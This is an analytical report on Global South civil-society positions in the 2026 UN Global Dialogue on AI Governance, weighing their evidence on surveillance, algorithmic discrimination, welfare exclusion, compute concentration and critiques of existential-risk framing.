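In *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global South Alliance put agreed "AI red lines" first among its criteria for a successful Dialogue. People worried about loss of control also use that term. The Alliance wanted states to work out how to impose moratoria, or suspensions, on systems that pose unacceptable risks, and gave mass surveillance and non-consensual sexual deepfakes as examples. It wanted governments to consider applying moratoria to the development, sale,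 purchase, use and cross-border transfer of such systems. Otherwise a company could test a product in a country with weaker protections, a practice the Alliance calls "ethics dumping".

In its submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum objects that a "pro-industry approach" tends to dominate debates on AI safety, by which it means that they lack binding standards based on human rights law. The submission does not mention extinction. It asks for compulsory risk assessments of high-risk systems before release and audits afterwards. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by Yoshua Bengio, as evidence that harms are growing and voluntary commitments have failed. The Forum evidently objects to unenforceable promises rather than to safety research itself.

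The Tech Global Institute focused more on who can test AI systems. According to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*, the institute asked for regional audit units, tests in more languages, and compulsory disclosure of how often systems fail, with separate figures by language and gender. Separate figures matter because a model can do very well in English and badly in Tigrinya and still have a respectable average. CADE's summary does not mention existential risk.

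### The five demands of July 2026

On 3 July, three days before the Dialogue opened, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance published a *Joint statement* (2026). CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) puts the two coalitions' membership at 45 and 26 organisations. CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy organisation that belongs to the partnership, reproduced the statement in full.

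The coalitions first object that a few American and Chinese companies control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water and have little power over the result. They conclude that the emerging order "lacks legitimacy". They do not mention extinction or loss of control, and make five demands of the Dialogue.

**End AI extractivism.** "Extractivism" is the coalitions' word for taking resources and work from the South while the profits go elsewhere. They want a global minimum standard that covers dignified work and the environment, and they want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a serious possible harm before scientists have proved it. A developer would have to show that a system was acceptably safe before releasing it. The coalitions have discrimination,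 pollution and damage to democracy in mind, but people who worry about extinction also describe their case as one where the harm would be grave and the evidence is incomplete, which is the kind of case the principle is for.

The coalitions want AI governance to follow the principle of **common but differentiated responsibilities**, which comes from climate negotiations. Under it, all states share a duty to act, but those that did more to cause the problem, or have more resources to solve it, should do more. For AI, the coalitions say this means global commitments to pay for locally led infrastructure and models in the South, because rules on trade, tax and intellectual property move wealth to the North. The principle is harder to apply to AI than to climate because emissions can be counted by country, but there is no agreed measure of a country's responsibility for AI's harms. China would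 be hard to classify under any measure, since the coalitions name its companies among the dominant ones while its government negotiates alongside the Group of 77.

To end corporate impunity, the coalitions want a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously threatens human rights. Their examples include spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons that rely on AI, and systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or bodies. They also want states to adopt a proposed UN treaty that would hold transnational companies accountable for abuses in their supply chains. The moratorium would restrict customers as well as companies, and spyware customers are often governments, including some in the Global South. The demand on weapons falls outside the Dialogue's mandate.

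**The coalitions want control of data to be shared fairly.** They ask for "development sovereignty", which would let countries set their own rules for data leaving their territory, based on their economic needs. This resembles the South Centre's request for sovereign control of national data, but the coalitions also ask for strong protection of personal data, a right for communities to decide how others reuse data about them, and collective privacy. Records without names can still show that most families in a village have a particular illness, and an insurer could then refuse to cover the whole village. The coalitions' proposals would give villagers a claim against their own ministry as well as against a foreign company.

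**Build public computing power.** Even an open-source AI model often has to run on a private company's machines. The coalitions therefore propose a "CERN for AI", a network of research centres with a coordinating hub, open to researchers and innovators from developing countries. The name refers to the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. A finance or technology minister from the South would find this demand the easiest to support. It somewhat conflicts with the first demand, though, because new data centres need the same land, water and electricity that the coalitions want to protect.

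### After Geneva

Both coalitions joined three others to write the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July. The five again asked for a precautionary approach and wanted the co-chairs' summary to name particular red lines. Most had appeared in earlier texts: biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design and AI that selects targets without meaningful human control. The list also included systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

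That last item is a catastrophic risk. The coalitions reached it through human rights law, which they use to decide what is unacceptable, and did not need the language of extinction. They also warned that the risk of harm rises significantly as AI assistants start acting across different applications and devices. They called for an accountable person in the process, mainly so that people could challenge decisions and get a remedy.

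| Organisation and date | Existential risk | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AUDRi and others, July 2023 | Leaves it out | Global regulation based on human rights |
| TUC and others, October 2023 | Ranks it lower | Action on present harms, a seat for affected people |
| ARTICLE 19 and others, 2024 | Leaves it out | Funding, participation, no military exemption |
| AlgorithmWatch, March 2024 | Ranks it lower | Binding rules, existing problems first |
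| Access Now, 2024 | Rejects it | Prohibitions, human rights checks on UN purchases |
| European Civic Forum and others, February 2025 | Calls it a distraction | Binding rules on rights and the environment |
| Loi and colleagues, September 2025 | Ranks it lower; takes long-term risk seriously | Accountability, rights assessments |
| Global South Alliance, April 2026 | Ranks it lower | Red lines, moratoria, fair participation |
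| Global Digital Justice Forum, May 2026 | Leaves it out | Compulsory assessments, public finance |
| Tech Global Institute, May 2026 (summary by CADE) | Leaves it out | Regional audits, disclosure of failures |
| Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, July 2026 | Leaves it out | The five demands |
| Five coalitions (Global Network Initiative), July 2026 | Leaves it out; includes weapons of mass destruction | Red lines, precaution, remedies |

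Only Access Now rejects existential risk outright, but organisations that don't mention extinction don't necessarily accept that it is a risk. An organisation may leave it out because it thinks the danger absurd, lacks expertise, or had only 300 words and wanted to use them for something else.

### Where the organisations disagree

ARTICLE 19 and Access Now judge AI systems by human rights law. They ask whether a system violates anyone's rights, and want states to ban it, assess it or compensate the victim. The Global Digital Justice Forum accepts all of this but adds an anti-extractive demand about who owns AI and who profits from it. Suppose a police force in Nairobi uses facial recognition on protesters. If a Kenyan company had built the system, paid its workers well and kept the profits in Kenya, much of the anti-extractive complaint would disappear, but the rights complaint would be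 just as strong. A harmless translation app that sends all its profits to California would raise the anti-extractive complaint but not the rights complaint.

The organisations are also divided over access, which is what governments in the South most often want. Access Now described the emphasis on capacity-building as one of the things that distract from AI's harms, though it called the wish to share the benefits understandable. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, make a similar criticism in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They say the Dialogue's organisers assumed that more AI is desirable and gave too little thought to who profits or whether the technology works. The Forum, by contrast, chose capacity-building as a priority and wants public money for it. If Access Now is right, governments' calls for AI infrastructure could draw attention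 away from present harms, as talk of extinction does.

Aneja and Gupta also want the companies building the most powerful models held accountable, including through compulsory disclosures and enforceable red lines. They complain that neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel's report clearly identified who is responsible for the harms under discussion. The Manushya Foundation (2026) was angrier about the Panel's report, saying the experts had gathered damning evidence of concentrated wealth and then retreated into "market-friendly remedies".

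Other participants in the consultation were much further apart. CFG, a European think tank whose programme on advanced AI includes how much autonomy AI systems should have, wrote *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Bryson (2026), writing as an individual scholar in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, hoped for "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat. She argued that AI is a manufactured product for which people should remain legally liable.

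### Complaints about access to the Dialogue

The representation claim is better supported in these documents than the distraction claim, because it is partly about published rules. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that non-governmental participants can take part in the Dialogue only "to a more limited extent" than states. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* adds that they needed accreditation and that nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. Someone without an organisation, such as an individual content moderator, would have had to watch online.

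In April 2026, 32 organisations sent the co-chairs *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue* counts more than 40, perhaps because others signed later.) They asked for:

- at least half of the speaking time for non-governmental participants, in sessions where they and governments could answer one another;
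- a civil-society liaison to work with the co-chairs;
- help with travel costs, visas and internet access;
- background documents at least seven working days in advance;
- protection from reprisals, which matters to anyone who criticises a government and then has to go home.

Giving non-governmental participants half the speaking time, as requested, would leave less for governments whose own lack of a voice is part of the dispute. If a two-day meeting has about twelve hours of speaking time, 163 delegations would have roughly two minutes each. Campaigners would not necessarily get the other half, because "non-governmental" includes companies. The Global South Alliance saw this problem and asked the organisers to distinguish civil society from other non-state participants, who may have far more money and influence, and to explain how they would select "relevant stakeholders".

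*Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, by the Paraguayan digital-rights group TEDIC, reports the view that participation remains "minimal and largely symbolic". After Geneva, the five coalitions said that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly. They asked for visa support, confirmation of places on speaker lists, and two weeks' notice of changes to panels. The last two requests suggest that some speakers had been unsure of their place on the programme. But the coalitions gave no figures for refused visas or speaking time, so outsiders cannot tell how common these problems were.

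Civil society did have ways to take part. Aneja and Gupta report that it sent more written submissions than any other group, and that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. The organisers planned to have a government representative and a non-governmental one co-chair each thematic session, according to CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network with members in more than 60 countries, gave a keynote during the governmental part of the meeting. He told delegates that he felt uneasy about the temptation to focus on the future and that the development of AI was "not inevitable" (APC, 2026).

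These facts make "excluded" too strong a word for organised civil society in Geneva, but they do not show that it had influence. Aneja and Gupta could not tell how much the organisers would use the written suggestions. The number of submissions also overstates the number of independent voices. Of the 25 organisations that wrote the *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (Global Partners Digital, 2026), 15 had also signed the April letter to the co-chairs. Many of them are professional advocacy groups with experience of UN procedure. They may represent data workers and surveilled communities well, but the Forum and the Alliance both still list such people among those left out of global discussions.

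## Which present harms are said to be neglected, and how well are they documented?

Campaigners who object to existential-risk framing mostly name the same neglected harms: surveillance, discrimination and exclusion. The Southern coalitions add poorly paid data work and the extraction of minerals, energy and water. There is good evidence that AI systems have been involved in surveillance, discrimination and exclusion in developing countries. It is much harder to find out how often this happens, how much AI adds to older problems, and whether the figures in campaign documents are right.

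The UN human rights office (OHCHR) was studying these harms well before the 2023 extinction statement. Its 2021 report, *The right to privacy in the digital age*, explained how AI can damage privacy and equality, and recommended that states suspend the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards were in place. The office was already warning that deploying AI with too little regard for human rights could have "catastrophic" effects.

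### Surveillance

Police using facial recognition load photographs of wanted people into a database, and software converts each face into a string of numbers. The software does the same with faces from street cameras, then estimates how likely each passer-by is to be on the list. If the estimate passes a chosen threshold, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person. A lower threshold flags more fugitives, but also more innocent people.

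OHCHR pointed out that a seemingly small error rate can do a lot of harm when many people are scanned. If cameras scanned a million faces a day and the software wrongly matched one in 100,000, police would get ten false alerts every day. Even a perfectly accurate system would be dangerous, because it could identify everyone at a protest. OHCHR's main worry was that people who know the state can track them in public will stop speaking, meeting and moving around freely.

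São Paulo's Smart Sampa, introduced in 2024, is the largest facial-recognition system in Latin America. It compares images from 40,000 cameras with judicial databases. By March 2026 it had helped police catch about 3,000 fugitives, according to BSS's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026), an AFP story. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition in Sao Paulo Leads to Mistaken Arrests* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, reports that police released more than 8% of the people they detained because the system had misidentified them. If that share applies to the 3,000 fugitives, about 240 people were misidentified.

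The 8% covers only mistakes that police noticed after detaining someone. Misidentification seems far more common in street stops. Brazil's federal public defenders and CESeC, a research centre on policing, concluded that more than half of the stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil involved the wrong person, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). Both figures could be right, since an officer can often clear up a mistake by checking documents before detaining anyone. But they cover different places and probably different periods, so they can't be combined into a national error rate.

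The reach of facial recognition is easier to measure than its accuracy. Pablo Nunes, who coordinates CESeC, counted 442 facial recognition projects in Brazil in 2025 that potentially put 87 million people under watch (Nunes, in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*). That is about two fifths of the population, though living near a camera does not mean the police are searching for your face. Nunes also argues that the technology does not help to prevent crime. Catching 3,000 fugitives is still a benefit, and a city would have to weigh it against the wrongful arrests.

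The evidence about who supplies Pakistan's surveillance and censorship tools is unusually detailed. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes a year-long investigation, based on trade records and a leak, of two systems. One is an interception system that phone and internet companies must install. An official who enters a phone number can see the phone's location and intercept its calls and texts. The system can watch more than four million people at once and uses technology from Utimaco, a German company, and Datafusion, an Emirati one. The other is a national firewall that blocks websites and private connections. Its main supplier is Geedge Networks of China, with components from American and French companies.

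Geedge has also sold its systems to Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), Geedge employees in China manage the systems remotely, and students at a Chinese research laboratory have had access to data about its clients' internet users. A government that buys such a system to control its citizens can therefore lose control of their data, a loss that the South Centre and several foreign ministers complain about at the UN.

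Amnesty's investigation is strong evidence of harmful exports but weaker evidence of harm from AI, because both Pakistani systems mostly intercept and block network traffic, which states could do long before modern AI. AI matters more for analysing the intercepted messages, since four million people produce far more than any agency's staff could read.

Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, made that point in April 2026. Her study drew on testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states who had been targets of digital surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports her conclusion that AI-powered analysis "unlocks the true power of digital surveillance" because it can combine data from many sources. People described censoring themselves, avoiding protests and going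 offline, sometimes only because they suspected they were being watched. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* says some groups removed critical words from their publications or rebranded human rights work as neutral aid.

This testimony is good evidence of how surveillance affects its targets. It cannot show how common their experience is, because there were fewer than two witnesses per state, all chosen for having been targets. Nobody has a reliable count of the protests that surveillance deterred.

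UN experts have also become less willing to accept facial recognition under any conditions. In 2021 OHCHR asked for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces until states could show that the technology was lawful, accurate and free of discriminatory effects. In June 2025 the chair of a separate body, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, called live facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing "fundamentally incompatible with human rights", according to Biometric Update's *UN cautions govts to safeguard human rights in AI procurement*. On that view, Smart Sampa would be unacceptable even if it were more accurate.

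### Discrimination

An AI system can discriminate even if nobody who built it meant it to. One common cause is skewed training data. Facial recognition software learns to tell faces apart by training on large collections of photographs, and if a collection contains few dark-skinned women, the software has few examples from which to learn to tell them apart. In a hypothetical example, the software wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 faces from a group that is common in its training data and 5 in 10,000 from a group that is rare in it. If cameras scan 100,000 innocent people from each group, police will get 10 false alerts about the first group and 50 about the second.

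The database can make this worse. Ashwini K.P., the UN special rapporteur on racism, noted in *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2024) that people of African descent are overrepresented in American police photographs because of past policing. An innocent Black passer-by is therefore more likely to resemble someone on file. Ashwini K.P. also described a similar loop in software that predicts where crime will happen. The software sends officers to neighbourhoods with many recorded offences, where they record more, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.

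In Brazil, CESeC identified 184 arrests through facial recognition in 2019, and more than 90% of the people arrested were Black, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. Ashwini K.P. cites this figure immediately after a sentence about false arrests, which could mislead readers because the figure includes correct arrests too. The disparity could come from the software's mistakes, where the police put their cameras, or whom judges order them to arrest. All three could be unjust, but only the first would improve with better software. To separate these causes, researchers would need error rates by skin colour and the racial makeup of the faces scanned and the people on the wanted list. CESeC also says the true number of arrests is much higher than it has been able to track.

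Ashwini K.P. cites a measured gap in error rates, but it comes from the United States, where software that predicts reoffending wrongly labelled Black people as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white people. For developing countries, she mostly cites reports of individual systems. One such system, used by the Delhi police, was reportedly accurate in only 2% of cases, but that figure does not show which groups were harmed most.

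Discrimination can also result from a poor proxy, which is an easily measured quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. Ashwini K.P. cites software that used patients' past medical costs to measure how ill they were. People who could not get to a doctor had low costs, so the software could rate them as needing less care.

In 2024 Kenya's new Social Health Authority began using machine learning to decide how much people should pay for public health insurance, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). Most Kenyans work outside the formal economy and have no official record of their income, so the authority asks about their homes and possessions, including whether the toilet flushes and whether they own a bicycle. The software predicts household income from 43 variables, and the premium is a percentage of the prediction.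 Lighthouse Reports says the software has set premiums for millions of people.

An invented example shows why such a tool tends to overcharge the poor. Suppose 50 households earn 10,000 shillings a month and 50 earn 40,000. The only question is whether the roof is metal, and the tool predicts that each household earns the average income of all households with the same answer. The premium is 3% of predicted income.

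| Household | Number | True income | Predicted income | Correct premium | Premium charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, metal roof | 20 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Poor, other roof | 30 | 10,000 | 17,500 | 300 | 525 |
| Better-off, metal roof | 40 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Better-off, other roof | 10 | 40,000 | 17,500 | 1,200 | 525 |

Every poor household pays too much and every better-off household pays too little. The total comes to 75,000 shillings either way, so an official who checked only the revenue would see nothing wrong. Asking 43 questions instead of one improves the predictions of income, but as long as they are imperfect, they will tend to be too close to the average, making poor people look richer than they are and rich people look poorer.

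Journalists who audited the real tool found this pattern. According to iAfrica, the tool appears to overcharge more than half of poor households and to underestimate the incomes of wealthier ones. It predicted twice the actual income for two farmers. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues report that consultants warned the government before the launch that the prediction method was essentially unfixable, and that other experts advised against using it at all.

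The Social Health Authority rejects these findings. In Radio Generation's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, the authority says that the model largely favours low-income households and that the method is a "globally recognised best practice", used in countries such as Colombia and Indonesia. But iAfrica cites tests by a researcher named Kidd, who found that a similar scheme in Indonesia had an error rate of 82% in identifying its intended beneficiaries, and one in Rwanda 90%.

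Kenya is probably the clearest case of AI discrimination in a developing country, because the audit compared predictions with incomes and found errors in opposite directions for rich and poor. The audit does not show that every poor family is worse off than under the previous flat rate, which can also be hard on the poor. "Overcharged" here means charged more than a correct prediction would have required. The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) reports that governments across Africa, Asia and Latin America use the same method to decide who is poor enough for cash or food, often with the World Bank's support. The same flaw may therefore affect many countries where no journalist has audited the system.

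Human rights law covers discrimination against the poor because it forbids unequal treatment based on property. In 2021 OHCHR advised states not to use AI to deliver public services where they could not effectively reduce the risks. In June 2026 it gave similar advice about high-risk areas such as welfare and policing, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. If Kenya's consultants were right that the method cannot be fixed, the premium tool would seem to be the kind of system OHCHR advised states not to use.

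### Exclusion from public services

AI can also cut people off from a service. A government links its databases, and software merges records that seem to belong to the same person into a profile, then checks it against the rules for a benefit. If the software confuses two people with similar names, one of them can lose her food ration because her profile lists the other's car.

This happened to Bismillah Bee, a widow in the Indian state of Telangana. Samagra Vedika, state software that the police had originally used to identify criminals, wrongly identified her late husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials relied on the software despite her objections, the Pulitzer Center reports. When they eventually admitted the mistake, they found another reason to refuse her. By then she had waited more than seven years, according to The Reporters' Collective's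 *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*.

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The government at first called all of these people fraudulent claimants. The Reporters' Collective estimates that over 15,000 people were wrongly denied food. That is less than 1% of the number of cancelled cards, but it is probably an undercount, because people without a ration card or much money may also struggle to appeal. According to The News Minute's *Should be cautious*, India's Supreme Court ordered field checks of all the cancelled cards and said the state should have been more cautious.

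Wrongful exclusions in Telangana are therefore well established. It remains unclear what share of the cancellations was wrong, and how many of the mistakes came from the software, from officials or from bad records. The cancellations are also several years old. Amnesty International (2024) took up the case only after Al Jazeera published an investigation in January 2024.

OHCHR warned in 2021 that AI in public services could discriminate against marginalised groups. It quoted an earlier special rapporteur on extreme poverty, who feared a "digital welfare dystopia" in which states match data to expose and punish people on benefits. OHCHR's main example was a Dutch fraud-detection system that a court had banned. Its 2026 report lists the automated denial of public services among AI's risks and recommends a right to challenge decisions made with AI, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls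 for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. Bismillah Bee did challenge the decision in her case, so a right of appeal will not help much unless the official hearing it is willing to overturn an automated decision.

### Languages that AI serves badly

Language models learn mainly from written text, and most of the text that developers can easily collect is in a few languages. Models are therefore trained on less text in Tigrinya or Nepali than in English, and they make more mistakes in Tigrinya and Nepali. Developers are also less likely to notice those mistakes, because fewer of their testers speak these languages. Filters that remove threats or abuse can fail for the same reasons.

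The harm from language errors depends on how people use the model. An awkward poem in Nepali does little harm, but the Tigrinya hospital translation that turned antibiotics into insecticides could have frightened a patient into refusing treatment. The danger grows when a clinic or welfare office replaces a human interpreter with a model that nobody has tested in the local language.

Campaigners describe the problem convincingly but rarely measure it. The Global South Alliance points out that many languages lack suitable models, data and benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Without a benchmark, a ministry can't tell whether a model that scores 90% in English would score 80% or 30% in the language its citizens speak. Santosh Sidgel, who runs Digital Rights Nepal, makes a similar complaint about systems built in rich countries and dominant languages (Sidgel (2026),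 in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*). He also says that Nepal's AI sector scored 0.68 out of 100 for maturity in a 2025 index. That score measures the country's AI industry, which could be tiny even if foreign models worked well in Nepali.

### Who controls the computing power?

The Southern coalitions put the American and Chinese share of AI data-centre capacity at more than 90%. That figure seems to come from University of Oxford researchers who examined the websites of nine leading cloud companies. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that they found 87 AI hubs worldwide operated by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and 6 by European companies. The American and Chinese share of those 132 hubs is 95%.

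However, this is a count of hubs regardless of capacity, so a hub with 100,000 chips counts the same as one with 1,000. The sample also covers only cloud companies, which rent computing power to others, so it leaves out machines that governments or AI companies run for themselves. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, states more carefully that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres "used globally by other organizations for AI work".

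Nobody has a complete figure for computing capacity. *AI chip owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many AI chips the largest American companies own and treats Chinese companies as a single group. Other owners, including smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects, hold a "significant minority" of the world's computing power, and Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of it. Some of those owners are American, so the combined American and Chinese share might be above or below 90%.

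Yi, Nie and colleagues come closer to measuring capacity, because they weight data centres by the money invested in them. They estimate that American companies operate 48% of the 775 data-centre projects outside the United States in their dataset. The estimate doesn't include the Chinese share, and the dataset may be incomplete. But it suggests that a country may host a data centre without controlling it, supplying the land and electricity while the operator answers to a court in another country.

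The coalitions' figure is therefore wrong as worded, or at least unproven, but their complaint about concentration is well supported. Only 32 countries have specialised AI data centres, according to the Oxford researchers, and more than 150 have practically none. A university in one of those countries can still rent computing power from abroad if it can pay in foreign currency and the seller is willing, but the seller sets the price and can end the service. OHCHR warned in 2021 that when governments rely on private companies to run their AI, the companies often gain access to data about much of the population.

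### Data work and raw materials

Southern groups give high priority to two harms that occur before anyone uses an AI system. One affects the people who label images, rate chatbot answers and remove violent posts. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that the coalitions called this labour "devalued" and "dehumanizing" in their joint statement of July 2026. The Global South Alliance adds that many of these workers live in developing countries and have precarious jobs. A worker who has to watch violent videos for low pay has a serious grievance whether or not the finished product discriminates against anyone.

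The other harm is environmental. Chips require minerals, and data centres use electricity and often large amounts of water, which a dry region may need for homes and farms. Old equipment becomes toxic waste. The Alliance argues that communities in the Global South suffer a disproportionate share of this harm.

These claims are plausible, but the Alliance's list of priorities for the Dialogue gives no figures for wages, numbers of workers, minerals or water. Some of these figures would be hard to produce. AI companies often hire data workers through contractors, so national labour surveys and the companies' own accounts may not show who did the work. The minerals in AI chips also go into phones and cars, and a mining company can't tell which product its copper will end up in. Figures for water and electricity should be easier to produce, because every data centre has meters. The Alliance wants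 AI companies to be required to publish environmental data, which would make it possible to check whether the South bears more than its share.

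## Does the framing serve rich countries and AI companies?

Singh and Vale argue that these harms get little attention because the people who suffer them have no say in which risks researchers study. They made this case in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, written for the AI Now Institute, an American organisation that studies the power of technology companies. Their newest examples are from 2021, so the objection is older than the 2023 extinction statement.

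Critics argue that people in the global North largely set the research agenda, and that this agenda follows from a particular picture of disaster. In this picture, a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any person, gets a harmless-sounding goal such as making paperclips and seizes resources to achieve it. Anyone who pictures disaster this way will want to know when superintelligence might arrive and how to give it human values. Research money is limited, so work on those questions leaves less for other questions.

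Singh and Vale give no figures for this claim. Testing it would require comparing grants for work on superintelligence with grants for work on weapons, automation or electronic waste. The comparison would also need to separate AI companies, governments and private philanthropists, because these donors want different things. Even a large gap would not show that Southern researchers would otherwise have received the money.

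### Whose survival counts?

Singh and Vale say that people tend to imagine existential risks as "one-hit knock-outs", like an asteroid. In their view, the size of a disaster also depends on who is exposed to it and how well they can cope. An earthquake that cracks plaster in one city can flatten another with weaker buildings. Similarly, a shock from AI that a rich country would survive might destroy a poorer society, and several smaller shocks might do so together. They therefore argue that populations in the Global South already face risks "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those in the usual account of existential risk. They give military, economic and environmental examples.

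The military example is weapons that select targets with little or no human involvement. Singh and Vale write that Northern states develop these weapons and mostly use them against people in the South. They cite Israeli and American operations in the Middle East and Africa, and a 2021 UN report that autonomous weapons had attacked retreating forces in Libya. Libya is their strongest example. Much of their evidence on civilian deaths comes from drone strikes going back to 2012, in which human operators generally chose the targets, so it is more relevant to remote warfare than to AI.

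Their economic example is the loss of work that companies had moved to poorer countries for the low wages. According to a report they cite, call centres used chatbots less than 10% of the time before the Covid pandemic and almost 25% of the time by early 2021. Countries such as the Philippines may have safety nets too weak to support the workers chatbots replace. But the percentages measure chatbot use, and a company that handles more calls can use more bots without firing anyone.

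Singh and Vale's environmental example covers mining, electronic waste and the migration that pollution might cause. They expect the Global South to suffer most because its environmental agencies have less money and its rules are weaker. The prediction is reasonable, but they don't estimate how much of the damage would come from AI.

None of these examples shows a people close to destruction. Singh and Vale are more persuasive when they turn to the standard definition of existential risk. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work they mainly criticise, counts "flawed realization" as an existential outcome, in which humanity survives and develops extremely advanced technology, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale reply that a world which avoided a rogue superintelligence only by accepting ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people should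 qualify. They would be right if the misery were permanent. But the definition does not yet cover their examples, because governments could still stop or repair those harms.

Critics are less fair to Bostrom when they treat the future value he worries about losing as simply the chance to keep accumulating capital. People can also fear extinction without appealing to future value, since it would kill everyone in the Global South too.

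In June 2023, Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked, "Whose extinction?" *It's time to talk about the real AI risks* (Ryan-Mosley, 2023) reports that she found it "a bit cynical" to worry about humanity's future while AI was already harming marginalised people.

### What could companies gain from fear?

Kaltheuner's remark appeared in coverage of RightsCon, a large digital-rights conference that met in Costa Rica a week after the extinction statement. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who says Google fired her for raising concerns about the technology, also spoke there. She said that treating a tool as if it acted by itself was a mistake and "a diversion tactic", and that the people who talked that way were the same ones who had put billions of dollars into AI companies. She mocked Geoffrey Hinton for comparing GPT-4 to a butterfly and then, a few months later, calling AI an existential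 risk.

Her point about agency matters because a public that thinks of AI as the actor will ask what AI might do next, rather than what the company behind it has already done. Gebru noted, for example, that low-paid moderators suffered post-traumatic stress while making ChatGPT less toxic. She and her co-authors wanted attention on the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of these companies, in a text that Rappler quoted before an interview with her by Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel.

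Amnesty International's *Global* (2023) describes a "double irony" in the extinction statement, because the companies whose leaders signed it had created the technology and had the power to make it safer. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, by a group of human rights advocates, makes the same complaint about a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the industry risked having too much influence over its own regulation (Malay Mail, 2023).

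Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, give the fullest account of how AI companies might benefit from fear of AI. They start with marketing. A company that says its product could destroy civilisation is also telling investors that the product is immensely powerful. The warning makes the company look responsible, and makes its own engineers look like the only people qualified to deal with the danger.

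Fear could also produce rules that suit large companies. Suppose a safety licence costs $10 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Luccioni and LaCroix list thresholds based on computing power among the measures that might shut out smaller rivals, depending on their design. A high threshold could help start-ups by exempting any that never train a model large enough to reach it.

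Finally, Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talk of "rogue" AI turned OpenAI's security failure in the Hugging Face break-in into a story about strange software behaviour, drawing attention away from ordinary questions about product safety and corporate responsibility. Their warning is sensible, but such talk may also weaken the company's defence against liability. Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and an executive who has spent years warning that AI might escape human control will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

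### Who promotes the framing?

AI executives use the existential-risk framing themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Three of the four people who briefed the Council that day ran AI companies.

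Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic describe the future in much the same way, despite their different cultures and strong reasons to sound different. Barkett concludes that this way of speaking comes partly from the companies' position and projects their authority over the technology's direction. If so, replacing Altman or Amodei as chief executive would not change the message much. But similar speeches could also come from similar evidence, since both companies see what their newest models can do before anyone else.

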